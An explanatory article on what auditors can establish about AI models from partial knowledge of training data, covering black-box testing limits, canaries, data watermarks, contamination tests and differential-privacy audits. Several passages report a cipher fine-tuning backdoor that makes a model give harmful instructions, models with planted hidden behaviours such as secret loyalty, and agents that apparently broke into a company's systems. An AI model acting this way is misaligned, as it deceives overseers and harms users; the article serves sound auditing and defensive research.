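# What partial knowledge of a model's training distribution buys an auditor

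## What can an auditor know about a model's training data?

An AI audit is a test of an AI model on behalf of someone other than its maker. For example, a regulator might ask whether a lending model treats two groups of applicants alike, or a newspaper might ask whether a company trained its chatbot on the paper's articles. The auditor is whoever runs the test, which is sometimes a separate team inside the company that made the model. Auditors often cannot look inside the model, but many know or control part of its training data, and what they can establish depends on which part.

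### Training data, training distribution and weights

Programmers build a modern AI model by collecting examples and running a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as layers of small connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Whenever the model gets a training example wrong, the procedure shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and together they determine the model's output for any input.

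A model's training data are the examples it is trained on. Developers of the largest models use billions or trillions of examples in pre-training, the long first stage, and then fine-tune the model on more specific material, such as a collection of radiological images. An auditor may have every fine-tuning example but know almost nothing about the pre-training data.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The training data might be a file of old tax returns, each labeled as fraud or honest. The training distribution describes the process that filled the file, by giving the probability that each possible return would turn up with each label. Someone can know one without knowing the other. A tax official may know very well what returns look like across the country without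 having seen any of the company's file, while a contractor may have the whole file but not know how the returns in it were chosen.

### Why questions alone leave the auditor guessing

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an output). According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access while company teams may see everything, and competition is making companies more guarded about their data. Outside access can remain limited even after a serious incident. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts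 AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

Black-box testing reveals misbehaviour only if the auditor tries an input that triggers it. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *p* of the inputs that the auditor draws at random. The chance that *m* draws all miss is (1 − *p*)^*m*, roughly e^(−*pm*). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/*p* draws to bring that chance down to η. For a 5% risk of missing the behaviour, that is about 30,000 draws if it occurs on one input in 10,000, and about three million if it occurs on one in a million. Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case. If the bad inputs are scattered at random, *m* queries hit one with probability at most *mp*, however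 the auditor picks them. Behaviour that is rare in testing can also be common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow, whose owner then drives in snow nearly every day.

Those sums still assume that the auditor might send one of the bad inputs, which is sometimes false. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an attack in which a customer fine-tunes a commercial model to read and write a cipher. The model replies safely to a harmful request in plain English, but if the same request is in cipher, it gives the instructions, also in cipher. No plausible sample of ordinary questions would reveal this. An auditing program that had looked at three examples from the fine-tuning file worked out the cipher, used it to ask the model how to make a bomb, and got an answer.

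Black-box questioning still works very well on some models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 inputs and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. They then had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit the models through queries alone, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But a model with only 25 inputs has few places for a flaw, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, which narrowed the search much as seeing training data might. The auditor also reported many other problems. Sixty percent of its checkable reports failed a check against the model, mostly because the effects were real but too small to pass, and 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw listed at least one problem.

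### Forms of partial knowledge

What an auditor knows or controls about the data can take at least five forms.

- Control of a few random examples: a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article it posts, and later checks whether a model assigns that number a higher probability than the numbers the publisher could have drawn instead. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*; researchers call such examples canaries.
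- A private labelled sample of the same task: a regulator who suspects a content-moderation service of bias collects posts whose correct treatment is beyond dispute, and keeps the collection secret, along the lines that Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) set out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.
- The input distribution: the tax authority in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues can draw typical returns from the population, whatever the company used for training.
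- The complete fine-tuning set: a provider that fine-tunes its model for customers holds every file they upload, which is the situation Egler and colleagues study.
- A fully synthetic generator: Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained models from scratch on nothing but random mathematical functions, so they knew the process behind every example and, for linear functions, the best possible answer to every question.

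The publisher with the nine-digit numbers knows the exact odds of the draw but may know nothing about the rest of the model's data. For a statistical test, knowing those odds can be more useful than a vague familiarity with all the data, so the list is not a scale from little knowledge to much.

The items also differ in what the knowledge is about. Only the fine-tuning file and the synthetic generator give the auditor information about what the model under test trained on, while a private labelled sample gives information about the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use such a sample to define an auditor's prior, the set of models that the auditor can reasonably expect to see. Their set contains all models whose error on the secret sample stays below some threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues make assumptions about the world, specifically the true relation between tax returns and fraud, but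 none about the model, which may come from an attacker.

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) considers another case, in which the auditor knows the learning algorithm, the number of training examples and the distribution the maker *should* have used, such as the population of the United States. The auditor tries to find out whether the maker used a different distribution. So "the auditor knows the distribution" can mean the distribution in the world, the one the maker should have sampled, or the one the maker did sample. A result that requires knowing the distribution the maker sampled doesn't help an auditor who knows only the distribution in the world.

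### Knowing the data and planting the answer

People who know what a model was trained on can also use that knowledge to test auditors who don't have it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They then ran an auditing program on the models without telling it which behaviour they had planted. With ordinary chat access, the program identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

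Such an experiment tests an auditing method. The 35.5% is one program's result on 56 models that its examiners built for the test, and it does not directly measure anything about other models. A commercial model with a hidden fault does not necessarily have a 35.5% chance of getting caught, because nobody knows how closely real faults resemble planted ones.

A single study can include both an examiner and an auditor with partial knowledge, which is probably why the two roles are easy to confuse. Egler and colleagues acted as examiners when they prepared eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes and kept the labels to themselves. Their auditing program had partial knowledge of the data because it could read each fine-tuning file. Liu and Yang were also examiners, but their auditor never saw a patient record.

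### Detecting, measuring, predicting and certifying

To detect something is to give a yes-or-no verdict. Did this customer's fine-tuning make the model harmful?

A measurement puts a number on a property and estimates how far off that number may be. An auditor can measure how often a model misbehaves by running it on a sample of typical prompts and counting, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method is imprecise when severe behaviour is rare. If a model never misbehaves on 1,000 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day for a service that answers a million prompts daily. Some measurements give only an upper or a lower bound. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes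 into the training data, then use the auditor's guesses about which canaries were included to derive a lower bound on how much the training leaks about individual examples.

Predicting means saying how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. An auditor who finds a cipher in a fine-tuning file can predict, before querying the model, that requests in that cipher will get harmful replies. The prediction may be wrong, since the fine-tuning may not have worked.

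To certify here means to make a statement about the model with a proved bound on the chance of error, under stated assumptions, which is less than the word implies in ordinary speech. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for fairness audits, says its bounds are a kind of certificate, but only for the metric audited, under the audit's own distribution and assumptions, at one moment in time. A certificate can also be bad news. The proved lower bound of Steinke and colleagues establishes that a training procedure leaks at least a certain amount, but it can never establish that the procedure is safe.

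Detection goes wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm when there is nothing to find, and a false negative is a silence when there is. With all its tools the auditing program of Egler and colleagues flagged 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful jobs | 56 | 44 (false negatives) |
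| 9,900 harmless jobs | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 |

Nearly two thirds of the 155 alarms are false. With the same test, about 95% would be false if only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful. The 1% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. A threshold strict enough to remove that one alarm cuts the detection rate to 6.2%.

Juarez and colleagues note that where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In a lawsuit, a false positive means accusing an innocent company. The threshold hardly matters in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, where every model has a planted behaviour and the program may submit ten guesses, so its score does not include a false positive rate.

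### Which designs also open up the model

If an auditor succeeds with access to both a model's training data and its weights, it is unclear which of them made the success possible. Goyal and colleagues recall, for example, an auditing game in which a team with both uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. In their own experiments, they vary access step by step, from the output alone down to the first hidden layer, and find that access matters a good deal for catching manipulated answers and less for estimating a fairness gap. But they don't vary knowledge of the training data, since "data" in their title means the number of queries.

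Most of the designs above are black-box, including those of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, Goldwasser and colleagues, and Juarez and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' canary test needs the probability that the model assigns to a given string, which an interface that returns only text does not supply. Garg and colleagues trained their own models, so they could inspect everything, but their main comparison uses only outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their program white-box tools in only some runs.

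The method of Steinke and colleagues works with either white-box or black-box access, but they define these terms differently. They call access white-box when the auditor sees the weights at every step of training, and black-box even when the auditor sees the final weights.

Egler and colleagues give the cleanest comparison between reading the training data and querying the model. Their auditor never had white-box access. They scored each set of tools by the probability that a harmful fine-tune gets a higher risk rating than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Freely questioning the model before and after fine-tuning scored 0.563, a standard battery of 330 harmful requests scored 0.761, and reading the fine-tuning file without querying the model scored 0.849. The best result, 0.865, came when the auditor could also use what it had read to rewrite the standard requests, for instance by putting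 them into a cipher from the file.

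## Can an auditor prove that a model was trained on particular data?

The auditor in Egler and colleagues' study could read the fine-tuning file. A newspaper that suspects an AI company of training on its articles can examine only the model, and it has to convince a judge. The usual method is membership inference, in which the auditor feeds an article to the model and computes the loss, a number that is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The auditor takes an unusually low loss as a sign that the company trained on the article. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can never be proof, however good the method becomes, because some articles are predictable and nobody knows how low the loss would have been without training on them.

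### Nobody can build the comparison

The judge needs the false positive rate, which here means how often a model that had not trained on the article would give it a loss this low. Researchers who work with small models can measure this by training dozens of them, leaving the article out of half, and counting how many of that half give it such a low loss. For a commercial model, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer collected a dataset containing the article and flipped a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is then the chance that the test flags the article if the developer deleted it. The auditor has only the one model that the developer trained and cannot train another, because the developer keeps the rest of the data and the training procedure secret. Even if the auditor had both, training a second large model would cost too much.

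So researchers have instead compared the article with other texts, most often ones published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, which alone may raise the model's loss on them. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reported success of earlier attacks on language models largely to such differences, without which most attacks did no better than guessing.

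Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that better-matched texts would not be enough either. Suppose that models that never saw the article give it a loss of 0 in half of all training runs and a loss of 1 in the other half, while every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. An auditor who accuses a developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 will measure a false positive rate of zero on any number of other unseen articles, but will wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers.

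Some researchers have tried to "debias" the comparison by taking suspect texts from just before the data cutoff and comparison texts from just after it. One team did this with research papers from the months around the cutoff of the model OpenLLaMA, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. However, the test covers only a narrow window. The official cutoff may also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data is newer than the stated date. Or the developer may have copied the relevant website a year before the cutoff. In that case the test finds nothing, because none of the suspect papers are in the training data, even though thousands of older ones are.

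Another idea is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have seen. This comparison is skewed because a finished article tends to be more polished than its drafts. Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model trains on that too. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still give the text with "Harry Potter" a lower loss than the same text with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. The same problem affects evidence from a real lawsuit, in which authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. A model could do that after reading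 only the books' Wikipedia pages.

### A random number repairs the test

The newspaper can fix this by publishing a string that really was drawn at random. Before publication, it draws one string x from a finite set X, with equal probability for each, and attaches it to the article. Later, the auditor computes the model's loss on every string in X and accuses the developer if x is among the k strings with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that if x is independent of the model, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the size of the set.

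The proof is short. Take any fixed model f whose training had nothing to do with x. Its losses put the strings of X in a fixed order, and at most k of them can have rank k or better. Since the newspaper drew x uniformly and independently of f, the chance that x is one of those strings is at most k/|X|. This is true for every f, so it is also true on average over all the models that the developer might have trained:

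Pr[rank(f, x, X) ≤ k] = E_f [ Pr_x[rank(f, x, X) ≤ k] ] ≤ k/|X|

The auditor doesn't need to know how training works, because the probability comes from the newspaper's own random draw of the string. A model might still give some string an unusually low loss by chance, and if the newspaper happened to draw that string, it would accuse an innocent company. The bound already includes the probability of this happening.

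With a random nine-digit identifier, |X| is one billion. If the newspaper makes an accusation only when the published identifier ranks first (k = 1), the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. If it accepts any rank in the first 1,000 (k = 1,000), the rate is at most one in a million. The newspaper should fix k in advance and account for multiple attempts. If it puts a separate identifier in each of 1,000 articles and sues when any one of them ranks in the first 1,000, the bound rises to one in a thousand.

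Scoring a billion strings is a lot of work, so an auditor would normally score a random sample, and the sample's size limits how strong the evidence can be. With m random alternatives, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developer never used the data) cannot fall below 1/(m + 1). An auditor therefore needs at least 999 alternatives to reach a p-value of one in a thousand, and at least 999,999 to reach one in a million.

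Both assumptions can fail. The draw is not uniform if an editor makes up the digits, or if the "identifier" is a date or serial number to which a model could assign high probability for other reasons. Independence fails if the number influences anything else that the developer might collect. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where crawlers collect it without readers seeing it. If another site copies the page and its code, a low rank still proves that the string got into the training data, but not that the developer took it from the newspaper.

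### Watermarks

A data watermark applies the same idea to a whole collection of documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, append one random string to many documents and later compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. In a version that readers can't see, they replace some letters with identical-looking Unicode characters, choosing at random which letters to replace in which words.

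Such characters can make the text less useful for other purposes. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, found that they cut Llama 3 8B's score on a trivia benchmark from 68.9 to 44.3. Their method, STAMP, uses paraphrases instead. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different secret key that influences its choice of words. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private, and later tests whether the suspect model gives the published version a lower loss than the private ones. All versions must come from the same process. A classifier that only counts words could tell human originals from machine paraphrases on four of five benchmarks, so a suspect model might give one kind a lower loss for reasons unrelated to training.

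If the owner publishes one version of the whole dataset and keeps five private, the ranking lemma alone cannot give a p-value below 1/6. STAMP gets much smaller p-values from a t-test, which requires the further assumption that each document is a separate piece of evidence. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) ran STAMP on models that had never seen the data and found that its false positive rate could exceed the stated level.

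The tests so far need the model's probabilities, but Huang and colleagues need only generated text. They draw 250 random pairs of common words as a key and have GPT-5 edit the dataset lightly so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Then they ask the suspect model for 20,000 question-and-answer items and check whether the chosen pairs occur together unusually often compared with all the pairs they could have drawn. Suppose 5% of all possible pairs occur together more often than some threshold. A random key would contain about 12 such pairs, and would contain 25 or more less than one time in a thousand. The bound on false positives holds for any model and any way of generating text, because the only randomness it relies on is the draw of the key. For the same reason, the dataset's owner should be able to show that the draw came before the queries, for instance by depositing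 the key with someone else.

In experiments on four models with two to nine billion parameters (weights), the test was positive in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. Those models had been fine-tuned on the marked data for three passes. Detection is much harder in pre-training, where a text may appear once among trillions of words.

### Text that is already published

Most owners never planted anything in their data, but they may still find that the model reproduces their text word for word, which is the kind of evidence the *New York Times* has used against OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a ranking test as well. Let P be the set of prompts the owner tries and U the set of continuations that would have been plausible. If all the continuations in U were about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is at most roughly |P|/|U|. Nobody can count U, but it is enormous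 for long passages. If each of 50 words had only two plausible alternatives, U would contain about 10^15 texts, and even a million prompts would leave a false positive rate of about one in a billion. The prompt must not give the continuation away, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" without having trained on the owner's text. The test's main weakness is that models can't recite most of what they trained on, so the absence of a match is only weak evidence that the owner's text wasn't used.

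The questions in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, are usually published in an arbitrary order, which can serve as a random draw even if the benchmark's makers didn't plan one. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compute the probability that a model assigns to the whole file in its published order and compare it with the probabilities for random shuffles. If every order was equally likely when the file was compiled, a property called exchangeability, then for a model that never saw the file, the published order is no more likely than any shuffle to get the highest probability. With m shuffles, the p-value is the number of shuffles that get a higher probability than the published order, plus one, divided by m + 1. Because this can't go below 1/(m + 1), they also cut the file into blocks, compare the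 published order with the average shuffle inside each block, and combine the results with a t-test. This gives far smaller p-values, but the guarantee on the false positive rate is then only approximate.

They ran the block test on public models, including LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, which is borderline after some 30 tests. Exchangeability was also a concern, because they suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in the exam benchmark MMLU were not in arbitrary order. They suggest that benchmark authors shuffle their questions before release and say so. A developer who reshuffles the questions before training makes the test useless, intentionally or not.

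Rossi and colleagues look for random strings that are already in the data. Code repositories and web forums are full of hashes, random-looking strings that a program computes from a file, and anyone can generate more strings of the same kind. They took 100 such strings per dataset, generated 127 alternatives for each, and tested whether the real ones ranked unusually high. On three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, the test identified all 31 training sets and raised no false alarms on seven sets that the developers had held back. Seven sets are too few to establish a low false positive rate by counting, so that claim depends on the mathematics behind the test. The mathematical argument is fragile, since the test raised false alarms when they deliberately generated alternatives with the wrong mix of capital and small letters.

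Independence is also weaker for hashes than for planted canaries. Nobody controls where a hash is copied after it first appears, and some hashes are all over the web. Wei, Wang and Jia cite the hash of an empty file, which appears in many error messages. A high rank for such a string shows only that the model saw it somewhere, not necessarily in the dataset in question.

### How many copies does it take?

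A test with a low false positive rate is useful only if it also detects data that the model was trained on. The best controlled evidence comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training data of language models and chose at random how many copies of each to include. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Each number is the probability that a passage from the training data has a lower loss than one they left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

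| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of one passage is almost undetectable, so the nine-digit number on one article would almost certainly fail to identify a developer that had trained on it, despite the method's guarantee. The newspaper can instead repeat one string across many articles or combine weak evidence from many different strings. Suppose each published text beats its private alternative 54% of the time. With 100 texts, that is 54 wins against the 50 expected by chance, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 texts, it is 540 against 500, and a result at least that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

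This is how Rastogi and colleagues detected benchmarks that appeared only once in the training data. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, of which each of four benchmarks made up less than 0.001%. Their test, STAMP, gave p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, while ordinary membership inference on the individual questions did no better than chance. The test of Oren and colleagues missed benchmarks of 500 to 1,000 questions that appeared once, but it became reliable at around four copies and gave overwhelming evidence at ten.

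Wei, Wang and Jia tested for single repeated strings in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. Length also matters, since one 128-character hash stood out after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Repeating a string many times inside one document helps detection much less than spreading the repetitions over many documents.

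Memorisation also depends on when a passage appears in training. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memory of them. Scale has opposing effects, because more training text dilutes a passage, while a larger model memorises more from the same number of copies. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* model, so the biggest commercial models may need more or fewer copies than the counts above.

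Repeating text to make it detectable has a drawback, because developers routinely remove duplicates from their data. *Copyright traps* are repeated strings that an owner hides in a text for this purpose. According to *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), most developers remove only duplicate documents, so the strings survive if the articles around them differ. A filter that looks for repeated sequences inside documents would delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying each copy slightly to avoid this. Changing four tokens in every hundred made removal very unlikely and lowered the detection score only from 0.90 to 0.87, on the same scale as in the table. A developer who searches for odd strings could still remove them, which is an argument for watermarks that use ordinary words.

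### Newer attempts without canaries

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) is the most recent attempt to make this planning unnecessary through a better calculation on a single model. Two of the three also wrote the paper that said membership inference was unsuitable as proof. The strongest attacks train extra models without the target example to measure how it scores on models that haven't seen it. Rita and colleagues instead query only the model they have, using near neighbours of the target, such as similar photographs or variations from an image generator. If the target scores much higher than its neighbours, they infer that it was in the training data.

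This method works well as an attack. On a standard set of small images, with the threshold set so that only 0.1% of unused images were wrongly flagged, the best version identified 85% of the training images tested. The older single-model method of Steinke and colleagues identified 23%, and the attack with extra models identified 97%. But the best version also used a snapshot from early in training, which an outsider won't have, and the test images were deliberately mislabelled to make them easier to memorise. With differentially private training, the 85% fell to 2.5%. Rita and colleagues did not test language models.

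It also doesn't answer the objection. They could set the threshold at 0.1% because they had trained 64 models and knew which images each was trained on. An auditor facing one commercial model would have to assume that scores change smoothly from an example to its neighbours, and that assumption fails for the article whose loss is 0 or 1 by accident. Neighbours are also hard to make for text. Rossi and colleagues note that even a generator trained on the suspect dataset produces text that differs measurably from the original. A page about Leo Osborne is about as near a neighbour as a page of *Harry Potter* can have, yet it would lead the auditor to accuse a developer who had deleted every line of the books.

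## How much privacy leakage can inserted examples reveal?

The newspaper wanted to know whether a developer had used its articles at all. When a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, the source of the data is already known, and the question is how much the model reveals about any one patient. The hospital may promise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on that leakage. An auditor can test the promise with canaries if the hospital lets the auditor add them to the training data.

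### What ε promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could lead to many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000, and matters little for the basic idea. If ε is 0, a patient's record makes no difference to the odds of any outcome. If ε is 1, adding or removing the record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, nearly 3,000 times. Suppose the hospital flips a fair coin to decide whether to include a record, and an attacker studies the model and guesses whether the record was included. The attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which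 is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

The usual algorithm for getting such a guarantee is DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example. At each step, DP-SGD draws a random batch of examples, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds the gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to the limit. No single example can move the weights far, and the noise hides much of its effect. The amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps can be used to prove an upper bound on the procedure's ε.

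But the proof applies only to the algorithm as specified. If a programmer sets the noise for the wrong limit, or runs more steps than the calculation included, the software's ε is larger than the stated value. The proof can also overstate the leakage, because it gives only an upper bound. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give both as reasons to audit. An audit gives a lower bound on ε, based on what the software actually leaks.

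### Training the model a thousand times

The most direct test follows the definition. Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea introduced it for machine learning in 2020, as Keinan and colleagues recount. The auditor crafts one example, trains the model hundreds of times with it and hundreds of times without it, and counts how often a membership inference test gives a positive result in each group. This is a form of data poisoning, altering training data to change the trained model. According to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 design placed the example in the direction where the ordinary data varied least, where fewer other examples would mask its effect.

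Suppose the test reports the example as present in 40% of the runs that included it and 5% of the runs that did not. The ratio is 8, so ε must be at least ln 8, about 2.1, before allowing for chance. To show that ε is at least 8, the auditor needs a ratio of nearly 3,000. That requires a false positive rate of at most about 1 in 3,000, which takes thousands of runs to establish. Keinan and colleagues prove that with enough runs and the right example, this method can get arbitrarily close to the true ε of any algorithm, but few organisations could afford to do this for a large language model.

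### Training it once

Steinke and colleagues replace the many runs with many canaries:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data and tails leaves it out.
2. Train the model once, on the chosen canaries and all the ordinary data.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. An auditor who sees only the starting and final models can use the drop in loss on the canary. An auditor who sees the weights at every step can measure how strongly each update pointed in the direction of the canary's own gradient, and add up the results.
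4. Sort the scores. Guess "included" for the highest and "left out" for the lowest, and abstain on those in the middle.
5. Compare the guesses with the coins, and count v correct guesses out of r.

Before looking at the model, the auditor should give even odds that any one coin came up heads. By the definition of differential privacy (with δ = 0), seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The guesses aren't independent, because they all depend on the same model. Earlier researchers who tested many canaries at once had to assume that this dependence did no harm, which Steinke and colleagues proved. They consider the coins one at a time and show that the limit holds for each coin even if the auditor already knows how the previous ones fell. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach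 a given total than the number of heads in r flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). As with the random strings in the ranking test, the auditor made the random draw, so the test needs no assumptions about the rest of the data.

The auditor picks an acceptable chance of error β, usually 5%, and reports

the largest ε for which Pr[Bin(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] ≤ β

where Bin(r, p) is the number of successes in r independent trials that each succeed with probability p. In other words, the auditor rejects every ε under which so many correct guesses would be an unlikely fluke, and reports the largest of them. If δ is above zero, the probability of a fluke rises a little and the bound falls.

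Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. The best possible attacker has an accuracy of 90% when ε = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, so the point estimate is about 2.2. But some of the 90 may have been luck. If the true chance of a correct guess were 83.6%, the auditor would get 90 or more right 5% of the time, so the lower bound is ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. This refutes a vendor's promise of ε = 1, because software that met it would produce a score this high less than once in 10,000 audits. A promise of ε = 2 could still be true, since software that met it could produce such a score about one time in three.

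| Correct guesses | Point estimate of ε | Lower bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 of 100 | unlimited | 3.5 |
| 5,000 of 5,000 | unlimited | 7.4 |

Even a perfect score gives a limited bound, so an auditor with 100 guesses can never refute a claim of ε = 4.

Abstaining from some guesses helps when most scores are ambiguous. Steinke and colleagues work through an idealised case with 100,000 canaries, noisy scores and a true ε of 4.38. An auditor who guessed on every canary would be right about 69% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.8. An auditor who guesses on only the 1,510 most extreme scores gets 1,439 right, which gives a lower bound of 2.7. With far fewer guesses, accuracy would rise further, but there would be too few guesses to rule out luck.

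They also audited a real image classifier, trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 5,000 canaries added. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by two percentage points. This auditor was unusually powerful, since it could see every step of training and insert gradients directly, each of which changed a single weight. Earlier work with many training runs found that the proved ε is close to exact against such an auditor, so the gap between the claimed values and the lower bounds is probably mostly leakage that the audit missed. When the auditor could insert only real images and see only the final model, the bounds were weaker, and they fell further as the amount of ordinary training data grew. The true confidence is also a little below 95%, because Steinke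 and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

### Three ways to miss a leak

Keinan and colleagues use three toy algorithms to show why a one-run audit can miss so much leakage. None of the algorithms offers any privacy, so the true ε is infinite for each. In their version of the audit, each coin flip chooses between two candidate records for one place in the dataset.

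The *Name and Shame* algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it, so the auditor learns only whether that one example was included. A single correct guess doesn't prove leakage, because a random guess is right half the time. If the auditor makes 100 guesses to gather more evidence, 99 of them are random, and the expected score is 50.5, compared with 50 by chance.

The *All or Nothing* algorithm publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor's best possible accuracy, averaged over audits, is 1/2 + p/2. If p is 1%, that accuracy is 50.5%, and the output is empty in 99 audits out of 100. No method that runs the algorithm only a few times can rule out a rare but complete leak like this.

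*XOR* publishes whether the number of 1s in a set of 0/1 records is odd or even. Anyone who knows all but one of the records can work out the last one exactly, and differential privacy has to hold even against such a person. The one-run auditor doesn't know the other records, which are set by independent fair coin flips. If there are at least two records, odd and even are equally likely whatever the value of any one record, so the auditor's accuracy is exactly 50%. Researchers call this problem interference.

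Keinan and colleagues prove that there are no other gaps. For coin i and published output o, they define

ℓ_i(o) = ln( Pr[o | coin i fell heads] / Pr[o | coin i fell tails] )

and show that the best guess about coin i is right with probability e^|ℓ|/(1 + e^|ℓ|). The true ε is the largest value this logarithm could take for any record and any output, against someone who knows all the other records. An audit depends on its value for the canaries the auditor guesses on and the one output that occurred, averaged over the other coins. As the auditor adds canaries, the lower bound approaches the true ε only if the number of canaries with |ℓ_i| close to ε grows without limit. That happens, for example, if the software handles each record separately and publishes a noisy version of it.

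A low audited ε doesn't prove that software is private, partly because of these gaps and partly because the canaries may be weak or the guesses too few. A high audited ε is much more informative, because software that satisfies ε = 1 will produce an audited value above 1 at most 5% of the time, whatever canaries the auditor chooses.

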